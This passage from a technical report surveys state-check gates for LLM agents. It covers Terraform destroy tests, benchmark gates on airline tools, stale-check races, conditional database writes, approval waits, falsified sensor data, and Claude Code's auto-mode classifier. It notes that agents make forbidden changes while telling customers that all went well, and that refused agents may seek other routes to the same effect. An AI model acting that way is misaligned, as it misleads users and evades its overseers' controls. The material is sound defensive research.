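
Code can check a rule if the data contains the answer. For example, a simple comparison can show whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. But whether a message contains personal information depends on what the message means, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) treats this as a question only a fallible judge can evaluate.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed the policies of three benchmarks and found that code could enforce 93 of 126 rules, or 74%.

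| Benchmark | The agent's job | Rules that code can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 42 of 51 |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 |
| MedAgentBench | Managing medical records | 34 of 57 |

Only five of the 93 rules needed anything complicated, such as tracking where information has gone. A language model wrote the medical rules, so the share of complicated rules might be different at a real hospital.

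The 74% also applies only to policies that were already precise. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that only seven of them contained verifiable rules. Most gave the agent no safety rules. A company whose policy amounts to "be careful with production" has to write specific rules before it can check an agent's actions against them.

The gate also needs access to more than the call's arguments. *PolicyGuard* (2026) sorted the 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy and found that 29 depend on the conversation or on something the agent must look up first. A check that uses only the arguments can't enforce those 29.

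Hong and colleagues found four kinds of rule that code probably can't enforce. They concern the agent's tone, its duty not to invent information, the order in which it gathers details, and common sense. A rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it belongs to the last kind, because "explicitly" is open to interpretation.

Rewording can sometimes make such a rule decidable. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code can check that easily, but the new rule would also block the tool for a customer who wrote "I want my money back". When a test is deliberately stricter than the policy, the extra blocks should be recorded separately so that nobody mistakes them for policy violations. *LEANGUARD* (2026) does this for two of its 45 rules.

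The alternative is to ask a reviewer a narrow question. *Think Before You Act* (2026) splits a policy into checks that code can run and yes-or-no questions for an independent reviewer. One such question is whether the agent listed the details of a cancellation and the user said yes. A reviewer is more likely to answer that correctly than to judge correctly whether an action is safe in general. The reviewer can still be wrong, so for irreversible actions it makes sense to put every check that code can run into code before relying on the reviewer.

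### Three tests for a destroy command

A gate on `terraform destroy` can have Terraform preview the command to list the resources it would delete, then run three tests on that list.

| The command may run only if | User mistake it stops | Legitimate teardown it also stops |
|---|---|---|
| No target carries a production tag | Wrong target: the user believes the command is aimed at staging | Retiring an old production service |
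| The loaded state file is the one last applied | False belief about current state: an old copy has replaced the current file | Dismantling last year's demonstration site from an archived state file |
| It destroys no more resources than this session created | Scope too wide: a request to remove tonight's four test servers reaches forty | Removing test servers that an earlier session left running |

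The gate should read tags, the labels that customers attach to their cloud resources, directly from the cloud provider. As written, the tag test blocks only targets tagged as production, so an untagged production database gets through. Requiring every target to carry a "test" tag would close that gap, but it would also block the removal of old, untagged test resources. Either version would block the removal of a scratch server that was copied from a production server along with its tags.

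The state-file test requires the gate to keep its own record. Terraform gives each state file an identifier when it creates the file, and a serial number that rises with each change. The gate can save both whenever Terraform updates the file, in a place the agent can't edit, and compare them with the loaded file before a deletion. This test would have stopped the DataTalks.Club deletion, in which an old state file had replaced the current one. It would also block a deletion by someone who had lost the current file and restored a backup on purpose. If a colleague makes changes from a computer the gate doesn't cover, the saved record will be out of date and the gate will block everyone's deletions.

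The session test is the weakest as written because it only counts resources. If *D* is the set of resources the command would delete and *C* is the set this session created, the test requires |*D*| ≤ |*C*|, so a session that has created many resources could delete as many that it didn't create. A stronger test compares identities and requires *D* ⊆ *C*, meaning that the session created every resource the command would delete. A subset can't be larger than the set that contains it, so this test blocks everything the count blocks. It also blocks some harmless deletions that the count allows, such as removing eight of yesterday's servers in a session that has created ten. That seems acceptable for databases and storage, but the count may be enough for servers that Terraform can rebuild from the written configuration.

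If the gate requires all three tests, it blocks any legitimate teardown that fails even one. The combined false-block rate is at least the highest of the three individual rates and at most their sum. If the tests would individually block 2%, 3% and 10% of legitimate teardowns, together they block between 10% and 15%. Separately, the gate has to make sure that nothing changes between the preview and the deletion.

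### Tools that carry out forbidden changes

The most detailed test of hand-written state checks comes from Reddy and colleagues, who used τ²-bench's airline domain. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing reservations, and another model plays the customer. The tool that cancels a reservation checks that the reservation exists, then marks it as cancelled. It doesn't check whether the policy allows the cancellation. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* points out that the policy warns the agent about this twice.

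A forbidden cancellation produces no error, and the agent may tell the customer that everything went well. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures as the agent, the database was left wrong and no tool returned an error. Retrying helps little with such failures, because the operator has no sign that a run went wrong.

Reddy and colleagues put four gates in front of the tools:

- **Cancellation:** the reservation must qualify under the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken.
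- **Baggage:** an update must charge correctly for bags and must not remove bags against the policy.
- **Passenger count:** the number of passengers must stay the same.
- **Read before write:** the agent must have read a record in the current session before changing it.

When a gate rejected a call, the tool did not run, and the agent received the reason and could try something else. If a gate itself crashed, the call went through. This keeps bugs in a gate from blocking valid calls, but it would be a poor choice for a gate that guards against deleting a database.

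GPT-4o mini attempted each of the 50 tasks five times. It succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without gates and 105 (42.0%) with them. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points. A repeat with 15 new runs per task found almost the same rise, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, as the share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%.

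The gain came mostly from tasks in which a gate fired, as expected if the gates caused it. In those 26 tasks, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result is only suggestive, because Reddy and colleagues did not replicate it and the confidence interval for the gain extends almost to zero (0.4 to 20.8 points). The gates fired in 43 of the 250 runs, so the stronger model still attempted changes that the gates refused. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern on the same benchmark, where moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. Both studies used older models, and current ones may break such rules less often.

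Some of the benefit may have come from the explanation given with each rejection, which told the agent which rule applied. The study doesn't separate this from the effect of the block, or test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well. The gates were also written and tested on the same 50 tasks, so they may work less well on new ones. The gain depends heavily on how often forbidden changes come up. It was 30 points on eight tasks chosen because they involved many such changes.

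### Which of the airline gates were right

Reddy and colleagues also compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a block as correct if the reference solution did not make the blocked change, and as false if it did. The audit covers a fifth gate, on basic economy fares, that was not among the four.

| Gate | Blocks | Right blocks | Block precision |
|---|---|---|---|
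| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Of the 320 blocks, 257 (80%) were right. The baggage gate was nearly always wrong and made 40 of the 63 false blocks. Without that gate, precision would be 92%. It has to work out an allowance from the cabin and the customer's membership, which leaves more room for error than comparing two passenger counts. The study doesn't identify the error. Because the gate is ordinary code, it would have repeated the error for every customer in the same situation.

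Some false blocks also do more harm than others. An agent stopped by the read-before-write gate can usually look up the record and repeat the call, but an agent has nothing to correct when a mistaken baggage rule stops it, so the customer doesn't get the change.

A correct block doesn't guarantee a better outcome. Reddy and colleagues tested the set of five gates with one removed at a time. Success fell when they removed the cancellation gate and rose when they removed any other, including the passenger-count gate, whose nine blocks were all correct. Some of these differences are probably chance, but the cancellation gate clearly provided most of the benefit. A team that tested only the full set would have kept the baggage gate, which mostly hindered the agent.

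One task shows why the cancellation gate did so well. The customer gives a false timestamp to mislead the agent into making a cancellation that the policy forbids. Without the gate, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 handled this correctly at most once in 16 runs. With it, they succeeded in all 16, because the gate checks the reservation instead of relying on the customer's account of it. An honest customer who misremembered the time would get the same answer.

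In another task, the gates fired repeatedly and the agent failed all five runs. It kept getting the same refusal and never found a permitted way to complete the task. The gates prevented the forbidden change but didn't help the customer.

As a control, Reddy and colleagues tested gates in the benchmark's shop, whose tools already enforce many of their own rules. For example, a forbidden cancellation returns an error and changes nothing. With the gates, successful runs on eight tasks fell from 40 of 64 to 37, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug in one gate, which blocked corrected retries that the shop's tools would have accepted. When a tool already checks a condition, checking it again in a gate adds little protection and can introduce errors.

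Yu and colleagues gated the same airline and shop with their compiled rules and a small open-weight model, and scored every change against the policy. In the airline, the share of changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). The gate seems to have stopped little legitimate work, since compliant changes fell only from 119 to 113 while total changes fell by two-thirds. In the shop, violations fell from 188 to 40 while compliant changes rose from 423 to 542. The shop evidently still had violations for a gate to prevent, perhaps because its policy also requires the customer's confirmation, which an order record doesn't contain.

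### Verifying identity before a change

Some preconditions concern what the agent has already done. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bank where the agent was supposed to verify a customer's identity before changing anything. The first design was a program that divided each conversation into phases and was meant to allow changes only after the verification phase. It failed because it had to infer the current phase and sometimes got it wrong. The agent made unverified changes in 4.4% of tasks with the program and 4.3% without it, and task success fell from 46.2% to 20.0%.

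The second design attaches the condition to the action, so before any call that changes data, the gate checks for a successful verification earlier in the conversation. If there is none, it intercepts the call and sends the agent an instruction to verify the customer first. The agent made 467 changes, all after verification. It completed 49.0% of tasks, not statistically different from the 46.2% it completed without a gate.

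The zero follows from the design, so it is more informative that the gate preserved task success. But the gate had few changes to block in this test. Without it, the model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, made unverified changes in only four of 93 tasks, and these were 1.4% of all its changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 made them in 41.7% of tasks and would have been a harder test, but Lim and colleagues report results with the gate only for DeepSeek, with one run per task. Written instructions cut Haiku's figure to 15.6%, though its task success also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%.

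A false block is unlikely here, because any change before verification breaks the rule by definition. The cost per task rose from $0.0091 to $0.0224, which Lim and colleagues attribute to longer conversations. Part of the rise may have another cause, because it is large for a gate that should rarely have needed to block anything.

### Matching a name to one record

An agent can pass every check on permissions and fares and still email the wrong Alex. To prevent this, a gate can require each name in a request to match exactly one record. If a name matches none, the user is probably mistaken about what exists. If it matches several, the agent has to ask which one the user meant.

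Exact matching is too crude for a phrase like "the launch document", so Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, propose scoring the candidates. Let *s*₁ be the score of the best match and *s*₂ that of the runner-up. The action may go ahead only if

*s*₁ > *τ* and *s*₁ − *s*₂ > *δ*

where *τ* is the minimum score and *δ* the minimum lead. Suppose *τ* is 0.8 and *δ* is 0.1. If Alex Chen scores 0.90 and Alex Kumar 0.85, the gate holds the email, because the best match is good but not clearly better than the other.

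The test covered 60 office tasks with five models, or 300 runs per method. Agents that had to act without asking always chose the right tool but acted on the wrong person or object in 24% to 26% of runs, while the gated agents never made that mistake. However, the tested gate used structured prompts in which the model compared the candidates itself, instead of calculating scores in code, so the result doesn't establish what an independent gate would achieve.

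This protection reduced task success from 74% to 31.7%, or to 26.0% in a stricter version that also required recorded evidence for each match. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that the gated agents never asked an unnecessary question, but that result covers only tasks with a single plausible candidate. In most of the other tasks, the request and the available records together still identified one right answer.

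By a rough estimate from the published percentages, the scoring gate stopped at least 127 runs with a question they didn't need. Agents that acted directly got 222 of 300 runs right, and agents with the gate completed 95. A question is much less disruptive than a refusal if the user is there to answer it, but an agent working overnight would stop.

A narrower gate might keep most of the benefit. Agents that acted directly were wrong every time the request was truly ambiguous or the right target depended on a date, as with calendar events that shared a name. They made no errors with similar document versions, similar customer accounts or near-duplicate records. The gate could apply only to the two kinds of request that caused errors, or only to irreversible actions.

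A state check can't help a user who gives a precise but wrong name. If the user asks for Alex Kumar but means Alex Chen, the request matches one record perfectly.

### Testing assumptions about a workspace

Some preconditions don't need a written policy because the command implies them. Running a script assumes that the script exists, and importing a function assumes that the package contains it. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for coding agents that infers these assumptions and tests them before the command runs.

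The detector parses the proposed command, and any Python code it would run, into a list of simple statements such as "this file exists" or "this package defines this name". It then checks each one against the workspace without changing anything. If one is false, the detector warns the agent and identifies the mismatch. When the detector can't decide, it lets the command through. In blocking mode, it also ignores a missing file if the command is meant to create it.

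Shan and colleagues tested it on 2,508 recorded actions that a keyword search had flagged as possible failures. People had labelled 1,401 of them as based on a false assumption.

| Method | Valid actions flagged (of 1,107) | Bad actions missed (of 1,401) |
|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 64 (5.8%) | 390 (27.8%) |
| Flagging every assumption without checking it | 995 (89.9%) | 30 (2.1%) |
| Best language-model judge by overall score (Qwen3.7 Plus) | 330 (29.8%) | 652 (46.5%) |

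The middle row shows why the check needs to read the state. With the same list of assumptions but no access to the workspace, it flags nearly every valid action as faulty. The model judge had a summary of the workspace, but it did worse than the detector on both measures and took a median of almost 18 seconds per action, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for the detector.

Many of the detector's 64 false alarms involved files that the command itself, or an earlier step, would have created before they were needed. Most of its misses came from assumptions it failed to extract from the command. In live use on 385 programming tasks, it checked 3,829 actions and warned about 50, of which 46 failed as predicted. The valid actions in the recorded set had all looked suspicious to begin with, so the live result is probably a better guide to how rarely the detector would interrupt ordinary work.

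Blocking the bad actions didn't help the agent solve more tasks. In 79 tasks where the detector had found a false assumption, the agent solved 48 with blocking and 48 without. Blocking did cut the agent's working time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%, because the agent no longer had to run a command that would fail and then work out why.

A command that names a missing file usually fails by itself and does little damage. An existence check would not have prevented the DataTalks.Club loss, because every target existed.

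## Making sure the checked state is true and current

A state check can test the right precondition and still let a harmful action through, because the state may change before the action takes effect or the check may read it incorrectly. Rewriting the precondition would not fix either problem.

### The gap between check and commit

The commit is the moment an action takes effect in the outside system. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a snapshot, a saved copy of a dataset. Once a snapshot passes validation, a team can promote it, making it the copy everyone uses. The times below are illustrative.

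| Time | Event | The snapshot's record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent reads the record | Validation passed, version 17 |
| 10:00:04 | Another process finds errors in the data and updates the record | Validation failed, version 18 |
| 10:00:09 | The agent promotes the snapshot | Validation failed, promoted, version 19 |

The agent's information was correct for four seconds. After that, the agent and the user who had asked for the promotion were both wrong about the current state, and neither had any sign that it had changed.

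A time-of-check to time-of-use error happens when something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on the result. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first published study of this error in LLM agents. It used 66 test tasks and emphasised attackers who change something after the agent has checked it. Its three defences together cut the rate of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

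Ordinary automation can also act on an outdated check, which contributed to a major outage of AWS's DynamoDB database service in October 2025. Several copies of a program were applying plans that direct traffic to the service's servers. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan. The slow copy, relying on its earlier check, then overwrote the newer plan with its old one.

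Agents tend to lengthen the gap between checking the state and acting on it. A conventional program may write a few milliseconds after it reads, but an agent may first spend seconds or minutes generating text, calling other tools or waiting for a person.

An agent could reread the record just before acting, but models do this unreliably. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated clinic-booking site where an appointment's location changed after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed nothing extra, two when it carried a reminder to verify and a link to the source, and 15 when it showed the current location. Yet when the same model approved insurance claims under a limit that changed partway through, it looked up the limit again without prompting and got all ten right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right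 unaided and nine when the page displayed the current policy.

It is easy to show the current value where the agent confirms the action, and doing so evidently helps. It would help a human approver too. But the value can still change after the page loads.

### Three conditional writes

A gate can close the gap between the check and the write by making the write conditional, so that the database tests a condition and applies the change in one step. The condition can take three forms.

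An any-change check blocks the write if anything in the system has changed since the agent read the record:

```
promote snapshot 42
only if system.change_count = 9310
```

A version check blocks the write if this particular record has changed:

```
promote snapshot 42
only if snapshot.version = 17
```

A precondition check ignores version numbers and tests again the facts that make the promotion safe:

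```
promote snapshot 42
only if snapshot.validation = PASSED
    and snapshot.promoted = false
    and snapshot.policy = ALLOWED
    and snapshot.integrity = OK
```

Any of these checks would have stopped the promotion at 10:00:09, but their results differ when the change is harmless. If the other process had only updated an audit field in the snapshot's record, the version would still have risen to 18. The any-change and version checks would have blocked the promotion unnecessarily, while the precondition check would have allowed it. If the process had written its note in a separate log, only the any-change check would have blocked the promotion.

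The test and the write have to be a single operation. *Transaction Isolation*, a page in the manual for the PostgreSQL database, explains what happens when two programs try to update the same record. The later write waits for the earlier one to finish, then tests its condition again on the updated record, so the record cannot change between the test and the write.

Terraform has something close to an any-change check. A user can save a plan and apply it later, but according to an answer on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform refuses to apply the plan unless the state file's serial number is the same as when the user made the plan. A colleague's change to an unrelated server is enough to block it. Kubernetes supports version checks. Its reference page *Preconditions* lists the object's version and its unique identifier as conditions that a caller can attach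 to an update or deletion. The identifier catches cases where somebody has deleted the original object and created another with the same name.

### Telling harmful changes from harmless ones

Zheng and colleagues compared these checks on sixteen operations in a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting a role. They paired changes that made the operation unsafe with harmless ones. A second program made each change inside the gap, so every trial tested the worst-case timing.

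| Method | Unsafe writes after a harmful change (of 1,600) | Blocks after a harmless change to the same record (of 1,280) | Blocks after a harmless change elsewhere (of 320) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate check, then an ordinary write | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Any-change check | 0 | 1,280 | 320 |
| Version check | 0 | 1,280 | 0 |
| Precondition check | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 1,600 harmless changes, the any-change check blocked all, the version check 80% and the precondition check none. None of the three checks let through an unsafe write when the harm came from a condition the team had written down.

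The version check's 80% is a product of the experiment's design. The check blocks after any change to the record and ignores changes elsewhere, and 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes were to the record. The precondition check's zero is also nearly true by definition, because Zheng and colleagues counted a change as harmless if the written conditions still held after it. That result shows that the database enforced the conditions correctly, but not how often a real team's conditions would block legitimate work.

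The false-block rate of a version check in a real system depends on how often people and programs make harmless edits to the same records. A further test gives some idea of the range. Sixteen programs changed records at random times while agents paused for 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, the version check's false blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts. When 70% of changes were harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the precondition check, 33.5% with the version check and 3.5% with the any-change check.

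In the same test, a separate check performed much better under random timing than the table suggests. Checking immediately before an ordinary write led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with up to 66.0% with no check. Most of the danger arises while the agent is thinking, so a late check removes nearly all of it. A late check is therefore well worth having for the many outside services that offer no conditional write. When a system does offer one, there is little reason to accept even a 0.2% risk for an irreversible action. The median precondition check took 0.19 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

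*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating a version change as a reason to recheck a pending action. Suppose an agent proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. Before the refund goes through, someone might correct the customer's display name, lower the limit to £90, lower it to £50, or issue the same refund. Each change raises a version number, but only the last two make the agent's refund wrong. The paper calls any version change a version conflict, and reserves the term decision conflict for a change that removes the justification for the action. Its gate lists the conditions behind each pending action and, when a record changes, re-tests only the conditions that depend on that record.

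In one simulation, a gate that stopped at every version conflict sent all 84,000 harmless cases back to the agent for replanning. Re-testing the conditions for the action sent back none, and neither method let a harmful action through. The 210,000 runs add little evidence beyond the 15 scripted cases, because the simulation repeated each case 14,000 times.

### Conditions missing from the check

A version check can partly make up for preconditions that nobody thought to write. Zheng and colleagues set up five hazards that their written conditions didn't cover:

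- a new job started to depend on a file that the agent was about to delete
- the approval for a role expired before the agent granted it
- another process promoted a newer snapshot first
- another process had already begun to replace a compromised password or key
- the shared pool of workers ran out of spare capacity

The precondition check let all five changes through every time. The version check and the any-change check blocked the three that altered the record itself, but both missed the new dependency and the exhausted pool, which the database stored in other tables. The any-change check missed these two because its counter had not been set up to cover those tables.

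For an irreversible action on a record that rarely changes, it therefore makes sense to require both that the preconditions hold and that the version is unchanged. The version check will rarely block legitimate actions there, and it protects against some hazards that nobody anticipated. On a record that changes every few seconds, requiring both would stop most legitimate work.

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, found a similar limit. At commit, Shu's gate compares the action and the permissions behind it with what the system originally approved. In 10,302 simulated cases, it blocked all 4,403 actions that had become invalid and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. Comparing only the action let through 60.5% of the invalid ones, and comparing only the permissions let through 39.0%. But on an outside suite of 2,560 attacks, a quarter still took effect, because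 some of them broke conditions that the gate doesn't compare. An honest mistake that broke the same conditions would also get through.

An earlier version of Shu's gate had the opposite fault and sometimes blocked valid actions. It required the permission's internal identifier to stay the same, but the outside system sometimes issued a new identifier for an identical permission. A gate should instead compare the content of the permission (who may do what, and under which policy).

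### Facts stored somewhere else

Adding a missing condition to the write is not enough when the fact it checks is in another table. Suppose a new job has started to use a file, and the write deletes the file only if no job refers to it. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, this condition worked if the job had finished recording its reference before the deletion began. When the recording and the deletion overlapped, the agent deleted the file in all 100 trials, leaving a job with a reference to a file that no longer existed.

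According to the PostgreSQL manual, in the default mode a write that has waited for another program gets the latest version of the record it is changing, but it doesn't see that program's changes to other records. The search for references can therefore use a view of the table that predates the new reference.

A lock that both programs use closes this gap. Any program must lock the file's record before adding a reference to the file or deleting the file.

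1. The new job locks the file's record and adds its reference.
2. The agent's deletion tries to lock the same record and has to wait.
3. The job finishes and releases the lock.
4. The deletion obtains the lock and searches for references with a fresh query.
5. It finds the new one and stops.

With the lock, none of the 100 overlapping trials ended in an unsafe deletion, and the median deletion time rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The lock protects the file only if every program that adds references takes it, including scripts older than the agent. PostgreSQL's stricter Serializable mode detects such conflicts automatically and cancels one of the transactions, but the programs that add references would have to use that mode too and be ready to retry.

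A lock in one database can't stop data in another company's system from changing. Lyu and colleagues had a gate approve a refund and then changed the refund policy, which was stored separately. A conditional write that tested only the order's version went through all 100 times, because the order had not changed. When the write also had to match the policy's version, the database rejected all 100. If the two systems can't be tested together this way, they would block an irreversible action. That seems right for deletions, but for a small refund, a check just before payment would probably be enough.

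Local copies of outside information cause the same problem. In one of the defective gates that Zheng and colleagues built, the precondition check read permissions from a cache that the system refreshed only occasionally. The condition was correct and the check was part of the write, but the gate missed every case in which somebody had just withdrawn permission.

### Versions and confidence supplied by the model

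A version check compares a record's current version number with that of the version the agent read. The second number has to come from the harness, which served the record to the model, but some tools ask the model to fill it in. Zheng and colleagues tested both arrangements on the same 3,456 proposals from three small open-weight models. No unsafe write got through when the harness supplied the number, but 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write when the model supplied it.

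Suppose the record is at version 17 but the model writes 18. A failed validation then raises the real version to 18. The check compares 18 with 18, finds no change, and allows the promotion. Phi-4-mini wrote a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always copied the number correctly, and at most 1.1% of their decisions led to unsafe writes. A stronger model would probably make this error rarely, but the harness already has the correct number, so the model doesn't need to supply it.

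Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help either. Zheng and colleagues measured how well stated confidence separated safe actions from unsafe ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.57, and the two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, scored 0.53 and 0.49. The models gave nearly all their proposals very high confidence. A more capable model might be better calibrated in general, but its confidence still couldn't reflect a change that happens after it last reads the record.

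### Waiting for a person's approval

If a person takes an hour to approve an action, a check made before the wait is at least an hour old when the action runs. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, simulated purchasing agents that shared budgets and stock, with some orders waiting for approval. Omnigent, an existing tool for controlling agents, made its budget and stock decisions before the wait. On average, it let through 107.6 orders, including 41.4 for which the budget, stock or approval behind the decision no longer held when the order went through.

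Checking again after the approval prevents such orders, but it can waste the approver's time. In another of their simulations, 10% of transfers waited one second for approval while other transfers competed for the same team budgets. When the gate re-checked the budget after approval, none of the waiting transfers could go ahead, because competing transfers had already used the money. The test deliberately created this competition, so the 100% failure rate doesn't show how often approvals would be wasted in an ordinary office.

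Reserving the money when the request goes to the approver preserved every approval. The reservation works as it does for a spending limit, but has to last until the approver answers. It doesn't reduce the number of refusals, because the budget still has room for only one of the two transfers, but the later request is refused immediately, before anyone reviews it. Reserving the money also slowed the system under heavy load. With 64 teams, 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second wait, compared with 18.0% with re-checking. With eight teams or fewer, all of them finished under both methods. Peng and Wu attribute the slowdown to their prototype.

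Reservations suit things that people use up, such as money, stock or seats, but not a fact like "this snapshot passed validation", because freezing the snapshot's record for an hour would stop another process from recording that validation had failed. For such facts, the gate should re-test the precondition at commit and go back to the approver only if it no longer holds.

### When the reading is false

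All of these methods assume that the database's record is true. If it isn't, a gate can recheck its precondition at the right moment and still get the wrong answer. The risk is greatest when the gate and the agent rely on the same source, because their agreement looks like confirmation.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) studied this on a simulated local power grid with many solar installations. Solar power raises the voltage of nearby lines, so the operator sometimes caps the installations' output. An agent asks to lift some of the caps, and the gate predicts whether doing so would push the voltage anywhere on the grid more than 5% above its nominal level. An ordinary gate makes this prediction from the same measurements and network records as the agent. When those data were correct, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones.

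Xia then simulated an attacker who falsified the measurements sent by the solar installations. The ordinary gate now approved 95% of unsafe requests. Requesting the measurements a second time reduced this only to 94%, because the attacker also controlled the second set.

Xia's alternative takes readings from customers' electricity meters, which the attacker can't alter. For each meter *j*, let *y*ⱼ be the voltage it reads now and *r*ⱼ the rise that the gate predicts there. The request passes only if every meter satisfies

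*y*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ ≤ 1.05

The gate also carries out part of the request as a trial and compares the voltage change with its prediction.

| Independent meter readings | Unsafe requests approved, under attack | Safe requests rejected, with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 11% |
| 4 | 3% | 22% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 37% |

Both trends follow from the rule that every meter must pass. As the meters cover more of the grid, an unsafe request is less likely to get through, because one meter registering the excess is enough to block it. But each additional meter is also another chance for a measurement error to block a safe request. If the voltage at some point would really reach 1.048, a meter there that reads 0.003 too high gives 1.051, and the gate rejects the request.

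In general, if each of *n* checks has a probability *p* of wrongly failing a legitimate action, and their errors are independent, the false-block rate is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 11%, sixteen such checks would block about 85% of legitimate actions. Xia's rate rose only to 37%, probably because the gate reads the most affected points first and many of the later points are further below the limit.

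The false-block rates are high partly because Xia chose difficult cases, in which every safe request would have brought the voltage to within 1% of the limit. With four meters and no trial step, the gate rejected 56% of safe requests that came within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. An operator could therefore take the extra readings only when a request would bring the voltage close to the limit. Reducing the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1% also cut unsafe approvals under attack from 4.0% to 1.4% and false blocks from 36% to 9%. Xia recommends that operators who add meters allow a small tolerance above the limit, which gives up some of the extra protection in exchange for fewer false blocks.

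### Attacks and labelling errors

The fall from 19% to 0.2% comes entirely from the attack cases, so it doesn't show how much sixteen readings would help with a user's mistake. Xia's labelling errors are closer to such a mistake because nobody falsified anything. Power lines usually have three live wires, called phases, and the operator's records list which one each installation feeds. In Xia's cases, the records put one installation on the wrong phase.

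The ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests when a label was wrong. Four independent meters reduced this to 28%, a much smaller improvement than under attack, because the meters' phase labels come from the same records, so the gate can assign a correct voltage reading to the wrong wire. Repeating the test with the installations' own measurements gave a similar result, 29%, because those measurements had not been falsified this time and an independent source added little.

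The trial step made more difference. Together with the meters, it reduced unsafe approvals to 12%, because the voltage did not respond as expected from the faulty records. The gate also rejected 30% of safe requests in these cases. Xia regards those rejections as correct because the records were wrong and needed checking, but they were still false blocks for the people whose safe requests were stopped.

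Making the gate compulsory doesn't make up for bad records. When Xia gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the gate as an optional tool, they used it in 93% and 100% of runs, respectively. Making it compulsory didn't reduce the number of harmful actions. The gate had approved nearly all of them, mostly because of wrong labels.

A wrong tag on a database would cause the same kind of failure. If someone has tagged a production database as "test", a gate that reads the tag from the cloud provider will get a current but wrong answer from an authoritative source. Reading the tag again, or through a different tool, would return the same wrong tag. The gate needs evidence that doesn't depend on the tag, such as how many customer requests the database answered in the past day. The counterpart of Xia's trial step would be to block connections to the database for an hour before deleting it, and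 cancel the deletion if anything stops working.

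## Deciding what happens when a gate fires

A gate that fires stops one action, but the user's task is still unfinished and the gate may be wrong. The system can then refuse outright, refuse with a reason so that the agent can replan, ask the user, or let a second model decide.

| Response | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse outright | Nobody can approve the action by mistake | A false block has no remedy within the job |
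| Refuse with a reason | The agent can often fix the problem without interrupting anyone | The agent may look for another route to the same effect |
| Ask the user | The user may know something that no system records | The user may be absent, inattentive or wrong about the same fact |
| Let a second model decide | It can interpret vague requests at any hour | Its errors are hard to predict |

The best response usually depends on who has the information the gate lacks. If a record has changed since the agent read it, the agent can read it again. If a purchase would exceed the budget, only the budget's owner, like the approver in Mohammadi's simulated company, can say whether it is worth an exception. If the user is wrong about what exists, asking them helps only when the question includes the missing fact.

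### Refusing outright

Outright refusal suits actions that no legitimate job needs and spending far beyond what any job could need. Few legitimate actions fall into either group, so false blocks should be rare. When one occurs, somebody has to change the rule or do the work by hand.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic, a specific instruction from the user can clear a soft-deny rule, but a hard-deny rule blocks an action whatever the user has asked for. For example, the agent may overwrite a project's shared history if the user asks for exactly that, but not if the user only asks it to clean up the project. The only built-in hard-deny rule covers sending private data to outsiders.

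This arrangement restrains an overeager agent better than it protects a mistaken user. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists `terraform destroy` among the actions that auto mode blocks by default, but only under a soft rule. If Grigorev had named the command and its target in his reply, the classifier would probably have let it run, even though he was wrong about what it would delete. An administrator can close this gap with a separate deny rule, which applies before the classifier evaluates the action and can't be overridden by any instruction in the conversation.

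### Telling the agent why

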